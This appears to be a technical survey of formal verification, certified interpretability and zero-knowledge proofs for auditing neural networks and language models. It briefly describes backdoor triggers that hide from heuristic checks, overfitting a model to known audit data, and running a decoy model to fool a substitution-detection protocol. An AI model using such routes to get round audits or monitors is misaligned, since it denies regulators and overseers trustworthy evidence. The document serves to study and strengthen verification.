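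In all of this work, someone had to write the proof strategy by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to automate that step using a *crosscoder*, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared list of dictionary features. A general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work for any model on which someone could train a crosscoder.

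At each layer, the proof bounds the distance between the model's real activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction. The bound is the previous layer's error multiplied by a factor K, plus a new error, as in the formula above. Part of the new error arises because several dictionary features can affect the same MLP neuron. A ReLU applied to a sum generally differs from the sum of separate ReLUs, so adding up the features' separate effects generally gives the wrong total. The proof handles this by keeping only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and bounding the effects of the others.

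The experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total at each neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. In one layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

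These gains did not lead to a useful theorem about the model. The bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole network, even though the model is tiny by current standards. The paper describes this as expected, because a crosscoder lists features without explaining the circuits that connect them. It presents its measure of feature interaction as the main result and the proof as a plan for later work.

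### Heuristic arguments

One response to the large errors that worst-case reasoning produces is to ask for less than a proof. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed formalising the "presumption of independence". In a heuristic argument, one treats two quantities as independent when nobody knows of a connection between them, and revises the estimate if someone points one out.

If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 all have the same sign, they add up to 100, but if their signs are random and independent, the total is typically around 1. An estimate of the typical case could therefore remain informative in a deep network where the worst-case bound is too loose to be useful.

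The two-neuron network shows how such an estimate can go wrong. For a point chosen at random in the unit square, each neuron exceeds 0.5 with probability 1/8. If we assume the neurons are independent, the probability that both exceed 0.5 is 1/64. The true probability is zero, because x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0.5 and x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 together imply x₁ > 1. Someone who noticed this could correct the estimate, but nothing would warn them that it was wrong.

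The presumption is a weakness when the verifier distrusts the developer, because a developer could train a model so that many small effects cancel on ordinary inputs but add up when a secret trigger appears. A worst-case proof has to account for this possibility, while a heuristic estimate would miss it unless somebody knew to look for it. Heuristic arguments are more appropriate when the concern is accidental failure.

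Gross and colleagues suggested typical-case guarantees of this kind as a possible solution to compounding errors, but left them to future work. The 2026 crosscoder proof still adds up worst-case errors.

### What the theorem guarantees

A compact proof guarantees an average score on a specified distribution. In the distribution used for the Max-of-4 models, every input is equally likely. Gross and colleagues state that the method extends to other distributions, but a developer would have to choose one, and the resulting average could hide failures in the cases that matter. If one request in a million concerns culturing pathogens, a model could answer every such request dangerously and still score 0.999999.

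A regulator could instead ask for a theorem about pathogen requests alone, with f equal to 1 when the model refuses. The template allows this if someone can define the set of requests and the meaning of refusal precisely enough for a program. Such a theorem would provide assurance about the model's behaviour without depending on the unit. The developer might use the unit to shorten the proof, but its label would not appear in the theorem.

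The brute-force proof gives the best possible bound without requiring any understanding of the model. A verifier therefore cannot infer from a high guarantee alone that the developer's explanation is right, although a high guarantee from a very short proof would be some evidence for it.

To certify a label, the theorem would have to score the unit itself, with f equal to 1 when the unit fires on a text that fits the label or does not fire on a text that doesn't fit. Such a theorem can at least be stated for the dictionary entry that responds to Arabic script, because a program can decide which characters are Arabic. For "text about culturing pathogens", f would need a classifier to recognise such texts, and the theorem would establish only how often the unit agrees with that classifier.

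## Certified circuits and replacement networks

In 2026, two groups used existing verifiers to check claims from interpretability research, so they did not have to write a proof strategy by hand for each task. One group checked whether a circuit matches the model it came from, and the other checked whether a sparse autoencoder or transcoder matches the layer it replaces. Both checks cover every point in a continuous region rather than a sample of points, but the regions are small.

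### Circuits that match over a region

The faithfulness score for the indirect-object circuit was an average over chosen sentences. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require agreement everywhere near a few reference inputs. Let f_G be the model and C a circuit inside it. Write f_C(z | α) for the output on input z when the parts in C run normally and all other parts are fixed at the values α. The circuit is *input-robust* if

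‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within ε of a reference input

Here δ is the tolerance, and the team set α to zero in its experiments. For images, "within ε" means each pixel value may change by at most ε.

A *patching-robust* circuit has to pass a different test. The input stays at a reference x, while the parts outside C take whatever values α(z) they would have on some other input z in the region:

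‖f_C(x | α(z)) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region

The verdict of ordinary ablation can depend on the replacement value, but a patching-robust circuit tolerates every value that the region can produce.

Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network, which gives both the same input and outputs both sets of scores. The verifier tries to prove that no input in the region makes the scores differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the circuit receives x and the model receives z, and extra connections copy the model's activations into the parts that the circuit leaves out.

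### Four meanings of "minimal"

A circuit with fewer parts is usually easier to interpret, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two binary inputs and six parts:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The network outputs the XOR (⊕) of all six parts. Two copies of the same bit cancel, so the output is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

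| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is such that removing it breaks the circuit | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

In the second row, removing v₂ leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is right. (The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is the first five parts. Those five are also locally minimal, so the full set of six shows the difference better, since v₆ can go without any effect.)

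Even a subset-minimal circuit need not be the only explanation. The part v₁ reads x₂ directly, while v₂ and v₄ recover it by comparing x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂. The network contains both mechanisms and has five subset-minimal circuits in all. Each one is faithful on every possible input, so we cannot use a proof of faithfulness to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues encountered the same problem when they found 85 circuits for XOR.

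The team's main algorithm finds a circuit by starting with the whole network and trying to remove each part in turn. It accepts a removal only if the smaller circuit is still faithful. One pass can leave unnecessary parts behind because some parts can only be removed in pairs. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network lacks this property because v₁ is faithful on its own but adding v₂ makes the circuit unfaithful.

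The property does hold under three conditions. The verifier must certify both kinds of robustness at once, the patching region must contain the input region, and any combination of activations taken from different inputs in the patching region must be one that a single input there could produce. The last condition is hard to meet because all parts of a real network respond to the same input, so their activations tend to be related.

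### Results on small image networks

The team tested four networks, which classify handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) or everyday objects (CIFAR-10), or help to steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). It compared certified circuits with circuits found by the same search using a weaker test, in which each removal had to pass only on the reference images themselves. Each circuit came from a batch of three images.

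| Network | Parts | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

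The sampling-based search took less than a second. All the certified circuits were robust because the search accepts no removal without a proof, so the small number of parts that certification added is the more informative result.

This holds only for very small changes to the image, with ε between 0.001 and 0.015. When the team raised ε from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST, the average certified circuit grew to nearly 29 of the 31 neurons, which is too much of the network to explain much.

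The low pass rates for sampled circuits also depend on how the test defines agreement. The main experiments on classifiers required the score for the correct class to stay within a fixed tolerance. When the team repeated the MNIST search but required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up instead, the pass rate for sampled circuits rose from 19% to 73%. Many of the failures under the first rule were therefore probably score changes that would not have changed the predicted digit.

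In the patching experiments, 38 to 58% of circuits found with zero ablation were robust, as were 33 to 63% of those found with mean ablation. The certified circuits for CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes each and kept about 66 of the 72 filters. The pass rates for that network exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier timed out.

In a further experiment on MNIST, one certified circuit was empty because the requirement held even with every part removed. The proof was valid, but the circuit contained nothing to interpret, and the team excluded the case from its results. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) notes that such guarantees are relative to the chosen inputs and form of intervention.

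### Circuits that survive a change of examples

A circuit certified for three photographs might have looked quite different if the researcher had picked three others. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify that a circuit's list of parts would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the examples. They run an existing circuit-finding method on many random subsamples of the data. They include a part if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits and exclude it if it is missing from more than that share. Otherwise, they make no decision about the part, and the final circuit omits it.

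Suppose each subsample drops each example with probability p, and someone changes r examples. With probability pʳ, a subsample contains none of the changed examples and gives the same result as before. The vote on a part can therefore shift by at most 1 − pʳ, and it keeps its majority as long as

τ − (1 − pʳ) > ½

For example, if p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, this holds for up to five changes. The guarantee comes with a confidence level because the method estimates the votes from a finite number of subsamples.

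The method does not need to analyse the network's arithmetic, so Anani and colleagues could apply it to GPT-2 small, including on the indirect-object task. Their language circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than uncertified ones, with equal or better accuracy. In an image model, the circuit for "African crocodile" kept a neuron for teeth and dropped an unstable one for birds. However, if nearly all the photographs showed crocodiles in water, changing five of them would not expose a water detector in the circuit.

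### Enclosing a set of paraphrases

Ladner and Althoff brought formal verification to the dictionaries that researchers use to interpret language models. They call a sparse autoencoder or transcoder a *replacement network*, because people read its features in place of the model's own activations. For a set H of activations at one layer, a replacement network is *δ-equivalent* to the model if, for every h in H and every coordinate j,

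|hⱼ − SAE(h)ⱼ| ≤ δ for a sparse autoencoder

|MLP(h)ⱼ − TC(h)ⱼ| ≤ δ for a transcoder TC

To build H, they make variants of a sentence, in the simplest case by replacing one word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. They run each variant through the model and record the activations at a particular later word. H is the smallest box that contains all the recorded points, so it spans the range from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each coordinate.

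The two-number autoencoder described earlier rebuilt (−2, −2.5) as (−1.8, −2.4). If each input number can vary by 0.2 in either direction, only the third dictionary entry is ever active. The autoencoder is therefore affine over the whole box, and its errors are

e₁ = 0.64x₁ − 0.48x₂ − 0.12

e₂ = −0.48x₁ + 0.36x₂ − 0.16

The largest error in the box is 0.424, at (−2.2, −2.3), so the autoencoder is δ-equivalent for δ = 0.424. This is roughly twice its largest error at the original point.

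Real dictionaries have thousands of entries that can switch on or off within the box. Like other verifiers, this one encloses each non-linear function between straight lines and finds the smallest δ it can prove. Ladner and Althoff also search the box for large errors, so the true δ lies between the worst error they found and the bound they proved. Checking one sentence at one layer typically took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

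The team had to run every paraphrase to build the box, so it could have measured the error on each one directly. The proof also covers the other points in the box. Some of these may represent rewordings that nobody tried, but many probably don't represent any sentence, and an untried rewording can also fall outside the box.

For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier typically proved a δ below 1. Paraphrasing changed the model's own activations by similar amounts. The gap widened in later layers, and loose bounds cannot be the only cause, because the worst errors found grew along with the proved bounds. The method also worked on a dictionary of 131,072 entries for Llama 3.2 1B. With one synonym, the median bound at layer 1 was 0.225, and the median worst error found was 0.055.

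### Which features stay at the top

An auditor who reads a replacement network looks at which features are most active. Ladner and Althoff compared the top 20 features for the original sentence with the top 20 elsewhere in the box. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. An overlap of 0.37 means the lists share about 11 of their 20 features. The table gives the lowest overlap their search found, averaged across layers.

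| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
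| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures probably make the features look less stable than they are on real text, because the point with the lowest overlap may not correspond to any sentence. The paper's opening example has the same limitation. For a request about culturing a sample, four of the top eight features in Gemma 2 2B had biological labels such as "mold growth and health implications". At another point in the box, all four had dropped out of the top eight. Ladner and Althoff describe an auditor who would then let the request through, but they do not show that any paraphrase produces that point.

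The search can also miss worse points, so a guarantee needs a proof. The verifier computes the range of each feature's activation over the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. In the two-number example, the third entry ranges from 2.72 to 3.28 while the others stay at zero, so it always comes first.

### Training for a smaller gap

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the error set that the verifier computes. This *verification-aware training* reduced the proved gap by about 90%. The autoencoder also became sparser, with an average of 14 active features per original sentence instead of 74, although it reconstructed those sentences slightly less accurately.

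The gap is still large. The median bound was about 50, while the median box allowed coordinates to vary by only 0.69 either way. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound was above 870. The training also helped with some box sizes but not all. When every coordinate could vary by only 0.01, the median bound was about 30 for the retrained autoencoder and 11 for the original.

After retraining, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff suggest that the model itself is largely responsible. GPT-2 changes its predicted next token for 21% of the paraphrases that replace one word with a synonym, and a faithful replacement network should change its output when the model does.

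This is a fair point, but the 21% counts real paraphrases, whereas the proof covers the whole box and may be too cautious. A more informative test would check whether the features stay the same on paraphrases that don't change the model's prediction. Someone using a feature as an alarm has a problem in either case, because the alarm can fail to go off when the wording changes.

Each guarantee also covers only one layer. To connect the guarantees across layers, the verifier would have to prove that everything leaving one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box. Ladner and Althoff report that their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

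Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, obtain a guarantee for larger models by bounding an average instead of a worst case. They run the model on activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, using only the dictionary entries that appeared in a calibration sample. The model's average loss R(M) then satisfies

R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη

where R(proxy) is the average loss of the rebuilt version and ε is the average change in loss due to reconstruction. The last term covers texts that need other dictionary entries. Such texts occur with probability η, and each can change the loss by at most Δ. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate these quantities from held-out text and add a margin for sampling error.

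They count the bound as informative if it is better than guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is a weak standard. GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all met it. Later layers of Llama-3-8B were easier to certify, the reverse of what Ladner and Althoff found in other models. Both results can be right, since a reconstruction can be accurate on typical text and still have large errors at unusual points. As with compact proofs, the average can hide failures on rare requests.

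### The label is not part of the proof

None of these certificates contains a label. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly exclude the interpretability of individual features from their scope. Ladner and Althoff took the labels in their opening example from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features with machine-written descriptions. If a verifier proved that the feature labelled "mold growth and health implications" stays active throughout a box, the proof would be just as valid if the label were "gardening". It would show that the unit responds consistently to certain versions of one sentence, but a person or a model would still have to decide what the unit responds to.

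Certification can count against a label. If a real paraphrase still fits the label but the unit does not fire, the label is wrong or too broad. Successful certification is weaker evidence for the label, because many labels may fit every sentence in the set.

Choosing paraphrases also requires human judgement. WordNet lists synonyms for each sense of a word, so substituting a synonym for the wrong sense can change what a sentence means. The verifier cannot detect this, so a person has to check that the variants still mean the same thing.

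A small error bound may also leave it unclear which features are active. When a language model rewrote the sentences, the median bound for the Llama dictionary at layer 1 was still only about 1.9, but for 131,037 of the 131,072 entries, the verifier could not determine whether the entry would be among the 32 that the dictionary keeps. Stability alone is not enough either. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement network that always displayed the same harmless features would have perfect overlap, and they warn that even a faithful one may have no feature for an unsafe subject.

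*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a statistical method, model-X knockoffs, to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the features it selects, but someone still has to name them.

A regulator could ask a biologist to confirm that every rewording on a list concerns culturing pathogens. The developer could then try to prove that the pathogen unit stays above its threshold throughout the box around those rewordings. A Finnish translation might well fall outside that box, in which case the proof would not cover it.

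## Proving claims about a hidden model, 2022 to 2026

Checking a compact proof or a certified circuit requires running a program on the model's weights. A regulator without access to the weights would have to take the developer's word for the result. Since 2022, several groups have built systems that let a developer run the program in private and then prove to outsiders that the reported result is correct.

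### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights:

com = Commit(W; ρ)

Here W is the list of weights and ρ is a random number that the developer keeps secret. Cryptographers call a commitment *binding* if it fixes the weights and *hiding* if it reveals nothing about them. The developer includes ρ to hide W. If a developer published a hash of a whole number between 1 and 100 without ρ, anyone could hash all hundred candidates and see which one matched.

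The developer (the prover) then makes a public claim about the hidden weights, such as "the model behind com gives output y on input x", and sends a proof to the verifier. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, list three properties that a zero-knowledge proof system needs:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true and both parties follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, the verifier almost certainly rejects it, however the prover cheats.
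- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns nothing about the hidden data except that the claim is true.

In practice, soundness usually assumes that the prover has realistic computing power. Wang (2026) presents *NanoZK*, a proof system for language models, and puts the chance of a successful forgery for a 32-layer model at about 3 in 10³⁷.

### From a neuron to a set of equations

Most proof systems can only add and multiply whole numbers modulo a large prime. The developer therefore has to round the model's weights and activations to whole numbers on a fixed scale, then express every step of the model's calculation as an equation.

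Take again the neuron with weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, bias b = −1 and input (2, 0). The prover fills in the intermediate values p₁, p₂, z and a, which have to satisfy four conditions:

w₁x₁ − p₁ = 0

w₂x₂ − p₂ = 0

p₁ + p₂ + b − z = 0

(z, a) is a row of the table T

The first three give p₁ = 4, p₂ = 0 and z = 3. The fourth handles the ReLU, which is awkward to write with additions and multiplications because it depends on whether z is negative. T is a public table that pairs each allowed input with its correct output, such as (−3, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3). A prover who claims the activation is 2 fails because (3, 2) is not in the table.

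Even a language model with 250,000 parameters needs about nine million such conditions. The verifier cannot go through them one by one, since that would be slow and would reveal the weights. Instead, the prover combines them. Suppose n multiplications fill a table, and row i claims that aᵢbᵢ = cᵢ. The prover finds a polynomial A with A(i) = aᵢ for every row, and finds B and C in the same way. All n claims are true exactly when some polynomial Q satisfies

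A(X)B(X) − C(X) = Q(X) · (X − 1)(X − 2)…(X − n)

The prover commits to the four polynomials before the verifier picks a random number s and checks the equation at X = s. If even one row is false, the two sides are different polynomials of degree below 2n, so they agree at fewer than 2n points. With 16 million rows and a 254-bit prime, a false claim would pass with probability below 2⁻²²⁸. Extra randomness keeps the polynomials' values at s from revealing anything about the weights. In most systems, a hash of the commitments supplies s, so the two parties never need to be online together.

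Softmax is harder to prove than ReLU because it needs exponentials and a division for every pair of positions in every attention head. With 32 heads and 512 tokens, each layer has 8.4 million scores. Wang looks up each exponential in a table of 65,536 entries and replaces the division a/b = c with the condition a = bc. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that softmax took 56 to 64% of the proving time in models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The matrix multiplications for the projections, MLP layers and output, which contain nearly all the weights, took only 4 to 6 seconds.

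### Classifiers, benchmark scores and explanations

Kang and colleagues were the first to prove the output of a classifier for full-sized ImageNet photographs. They used MobileNet v2, a network small enough for phones, with 8-bit weights, and avoided softmax by having the model return its raw scores. Proving the output for one image took 163 seconds with the smallest version, which put the right category in its top five 59% of the time, and 41 minutes with the most accurate, which reached 79%. These times leave out the commitment to the weights, which takes about as long again.

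They also designed a procedure for proving a model's accuracy. The developer commits to the weights and the customer commits to a test set before the developer sees it. The number of test images depends on how far the measured accuracy may overstate the real one. For a margin ε and 95% confidence, it is

n = ln(1/0.05) / (2ε²)

A margin of five percentage points takes 600 images and costs about $100 with the smallest MobileNet. A margin of one point takes almost 15,000 images and costs about $2,500.

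*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* extended this to many kinds of model, including a tiny language model called nanoGPT. In this system, a language model needs a separate proof for each token, and a proof for nanoGPT took 46 minutes. The developer can publish the proofs as a bundle, which reveals every output, or make one more proof that reveals only the final score.

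*ExpProof* is closer to interpretability because it proves that a developer computed an explanation correctly. The explanations come from LIME, a method that samples random points around an input, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The largest weights show which properties of the input mattered most. A bank that wanted to hide discrimination could run LIME on a different model, but *ExpProof* prevents this with a commitment. The bank could also resample until the explanation looked harmless. To prevent this, the bank and the customer each contribute a random number, and the sample points depend on the sum of the two.

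Fitting the weighted sum inside the proof would take a lot of computation, so Yadav and colleagues have the bank fit it outside the proof and prove only that the result is close to the best possible fit. Their proofs took at most 1.5 minutes for small neural networks. A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME properly, but LIME can still describe the model poorly.

### Language models

In 2024 a system called zkLLM extended proofs to models with billions of parameters, using special methods for softmax and a prover that runs on graphics processors. Anchuri and colleagues report that it takes 388 seconds for one inference by Llama-2-7B. The table compares it with some other systems. The hardware differs between rows, so the times give only a rough idea of progress.

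| Source of the figures | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | One image, most accurate MobileNet v2 | 2,458 s | 6 kB |
| *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* | One token, nanoGPT (250,000 parameters) | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB |
| Yadav and colleagues | One LIME explanation, small network | up to 90 s | 13 kB |
| Anchuri and colleagues, on zkLLM | One inference, Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 388 s | 183 kB |
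| Liang and colleagues | 512 tokens, models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s | 17–20 MiB |

Liang and colleagues also estimate 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. They timed each kind of operation separately on made-up numbers of the right dimensions and added up the results instead of timing complete proofs, so a finished system could be slower.

Small models have become much faster to prove. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) proves nanoGPT in 14 seconds on a laptop, compared with 237 seconds in a published benchmark of ezkl, the toolkit that produced the 46-minute figure. The gap between the two ezkl figures shows how much such timings depend on the software version and the machine.

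Wang proves each layer separately with small proofs and uses hashes to tie each layer's output to the next layer's input, so many machines can work at once. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kB. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 and projected a time of 14 minutes for the smallest GPT-2, which is six times as wide.

The newest figures come from *Sable*, published in November 2026. Its prover takes about 23 milliseconds per token for a text of roughly 4,000 tokens, or about a minute and a half, and a little more per token for a text four times as long. Renting the graphics processor costs 6.4 cents for the shorter text. Running the model on the same text without a proof takes 1.86 seconds, so proving takes about 50 times as long. That is too slow for every message in a conversation but practical for an audit.

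A verifier who accepts a weaker guarantee can use a method that takes much less computation. In a method by Anchuri and colleagues, the developer commits to every intermediate value of a run with a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the hashes in pairs, until a single hash remains. To show that one value out of a million belongs to the tree, the developer reveals that value and about 20 hashes. The verifier asks for the values along one path of neurons through the network and recomputes them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12 milliseconds. However, the developer has to reveal the weights on the path, and the verifier can miss errors elsewhere in the network.

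### Proofs of training

None of these proofs covers how the weights were trained. To prove, for instance, that it had removed all texts about culturing pathogens from the training data, a developer would have to prove the training itself, repeating the proof for every update to the weights.

Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 system, Kaizen, that takes 882 seconds to prove each update to an image network with 10 million parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shortens the proving time by covering only fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Each update takes 16.8 seconds to prove, so 10,000 updates would take about two days. The final proof is 4.1 MB.

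In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The computation this takes does not depend on how long training took, and for many purposes the score is what the auditor wants to know. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", the method does not prove how the model was trained, so it cannot settle a claim about the training data.

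*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed a way for developers to prove how they trained the largest models. The developer would commit to the data, the starting weights and the training procedure, and would publish hashes of intermediate results throughout the run. Devices on the network would separately record the traffic between machines. An auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would rerun only those steps and prove that they match both records.

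Nobody has built this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working version is about 36 months away and would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training. An earlier estimate for existing methods was roughly 500,000 times the cost of training. They also list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or architectures that use only some of their weights for each token, and many of the newest models use both.

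### A statement about the pathogen unit

The following example shows what the hypothetical developer could prove about its pathogen unit with these methods. The unit, one entry of a sparse autoencoder, has encoder direction e, bias β and threshold t.

*Public information:*

- a commitment com_W to the model's weights
- a commitment com_D to e, β and t
- a set P of 3,000 texts about culturing pathogens and a set H of 10,000 harmless texts, which the verifier chose after receiving both commitments
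- the claimed results: the unit fires on 2,994 texts in P and on 4 in H

*Statement:* the developer knows W, e, β, t and two random numbers ρ and ρ′ such that

1. com_W = Commit(W; ρ) and com_D = Commit((e, β, t); ρ′);
2. for every text x in P and H, h(x) is the vector that the model with weights W computes at the agreed layer, at the last token of x;
3. a(x) = ReLU(e · h(x) + β);
4. a(x) > t for exactly 2,994 texts in P and exactly 4 texts in H.

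The unit adds very little computation, because step 3 is one dot product and one ReLU per text. A TopK dictionary would need more, because each entry's activation depends on all the others. Nearly all the computation is in step 2. For texts of 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion parameters, the timings from Liang and colleagues imply about 20 days on one graphics processor. The texts can be split across machines, and the proof has to cover the model only up to the layer that the unit reads.

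A valid proof shows that the developer computed the counts correctly, from the specified layer and with the specified threshold. It also shows that the counts came from the model committed to in com_W. To show that this is the deployed model, the developer also has to prove that the answers users receive come from the model committed to in the same com_W.

The proof establishes the feature's meaning only for these 13,000 texts, and only if the verifier sorted them correctly. As with any random sample, the firing rates generalize at most to the collection the texts came from. The proof does not address coverage, because the statement it proves does not include dangerous requests outside P and H.

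An intervention is also a calculation, so the developer could commit to a rule for switching the unit off and prove how many refusals stop when the unit is off.

None of the systems described so far proves a claim of this kind about a learned unit. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field into proofs of training, testing and inference, with no category for a model's internal parts. Such a proof seems technically possible, because the auditor in *zkLLMPoT* chooses the scoring function, which could be the firing rate of a unit.

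### Dictionary features as a fingerprint

The closest thing to a proof about learned features is a protocol by one independent researcher. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) uses dictionary features to check which model a company is serving, and claims to be the first to commit to such features for verification.

For each token of an answer, the company runs a public sparse autoencoder on one layer and records the 32 most active entries with their values. It puts these records in a Merkle tree and sends the root with the answer. After receiving the root, the verifier picks random positions and asks to see their records. It compares them with reference activations from 96 test prompts, allowing for small differences caused by hardware, and rejects the session if they differ too much. In an earlier scheme, the verifier asked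 for internal values only after the company had answered, so a company could serve users from a model that was cheaper to run and use the advertised one just for the verifier.

Liu tested the protocol on three models with up to 9 billion parameters, against 17 attempts to pass off another model as the advertised one. Some attackers had fine-tuned the substitute to imitate the advertised model's features. The protocol detected all 17 attempts. The commitments slowed the service by about 2% when the company processed requests in batches of 32. Liu estimates the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 1,000 to 10,000 times, though *Sable* has since reported a much lower figure.

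The guarantee is statistical, and nobody has tested it against a fully retrained substitute. A company can also evade it by running the advertised model alongside the substitute and committing to the advertised model's features. Liu responds that this reduces the time by only about 3%, so a company that wants to cut costs has no reason to do it. But a developer that wants to hide a dangerous model may accept the expense.

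The protocol uses features only as a fingerprint. Like the certificates for replacement networks, it does not depend on their labels.

### Where certificates fail

A sound proof can still mislead the verifier if the claim it proves is not the one the verifier cares about. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) shows that the assumption that a model will behave the same way after passing an audit fails when the developer knows the audit data in advance. The paper's model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy, but it was right less than 30% of the time on new data of the same kind. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the problem. Six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable, some because they proposed to use public datasets.

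A claim about a unit is even easier to rig in this way. Suppose the layer has 4,096 numbers per token and the developer knows 4,000 test texts in advance. Unless the activations line up in an unusual way, some direction and threshold will perfectly separate the texts labelled "pathogen" from the rest, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. The developer could commit to that direction and prove a perfect result. The verifier in the illustration therefore chooses the texts only after receiving both commitments.

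Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit needs fresh data independent of the model, and they warn against using the same test set twice. In the illustration, the developer has to see all 13,000 texts to make the proof, so the verifier would need new ones for the next version of the model. Few people can write realistic texts about culturing pathogens, and a regulator may not want to give thousands of them to a developer.

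Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out another gap: existing systems prove a rounded, whole-number version of a model, while graphics processors run the original with floating-point numbers. They consider this acceptable for inference. The differences are usually tiny, but when a text brings the unit close to its threshold, the unit could count as firing in one version and not in the other. *Sable* narrows the gap with software that runs the same calculation the proof covers, but a company would have to use that software for its customers too.

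A soundness theorem applies to a protocol, but the program that implements it can still contain bugs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for commercial language models, reports attempts to fool its verifier by changing values by one, deleting conditions and substituting another response, among other methods. The verifier rejected them all on a small test case. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the verifier would reject every invalid proof.

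### Trusted hardware and auditors with the weights

A verifier can also use hardware, rather than a cryptographic proof, to check a calculation on hidden weights. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran. The verifier checks the signature against a key from the manufacturer. *Attestable Audits*, the proposal for developers and auditors who distrust each other, relies on such hardware.

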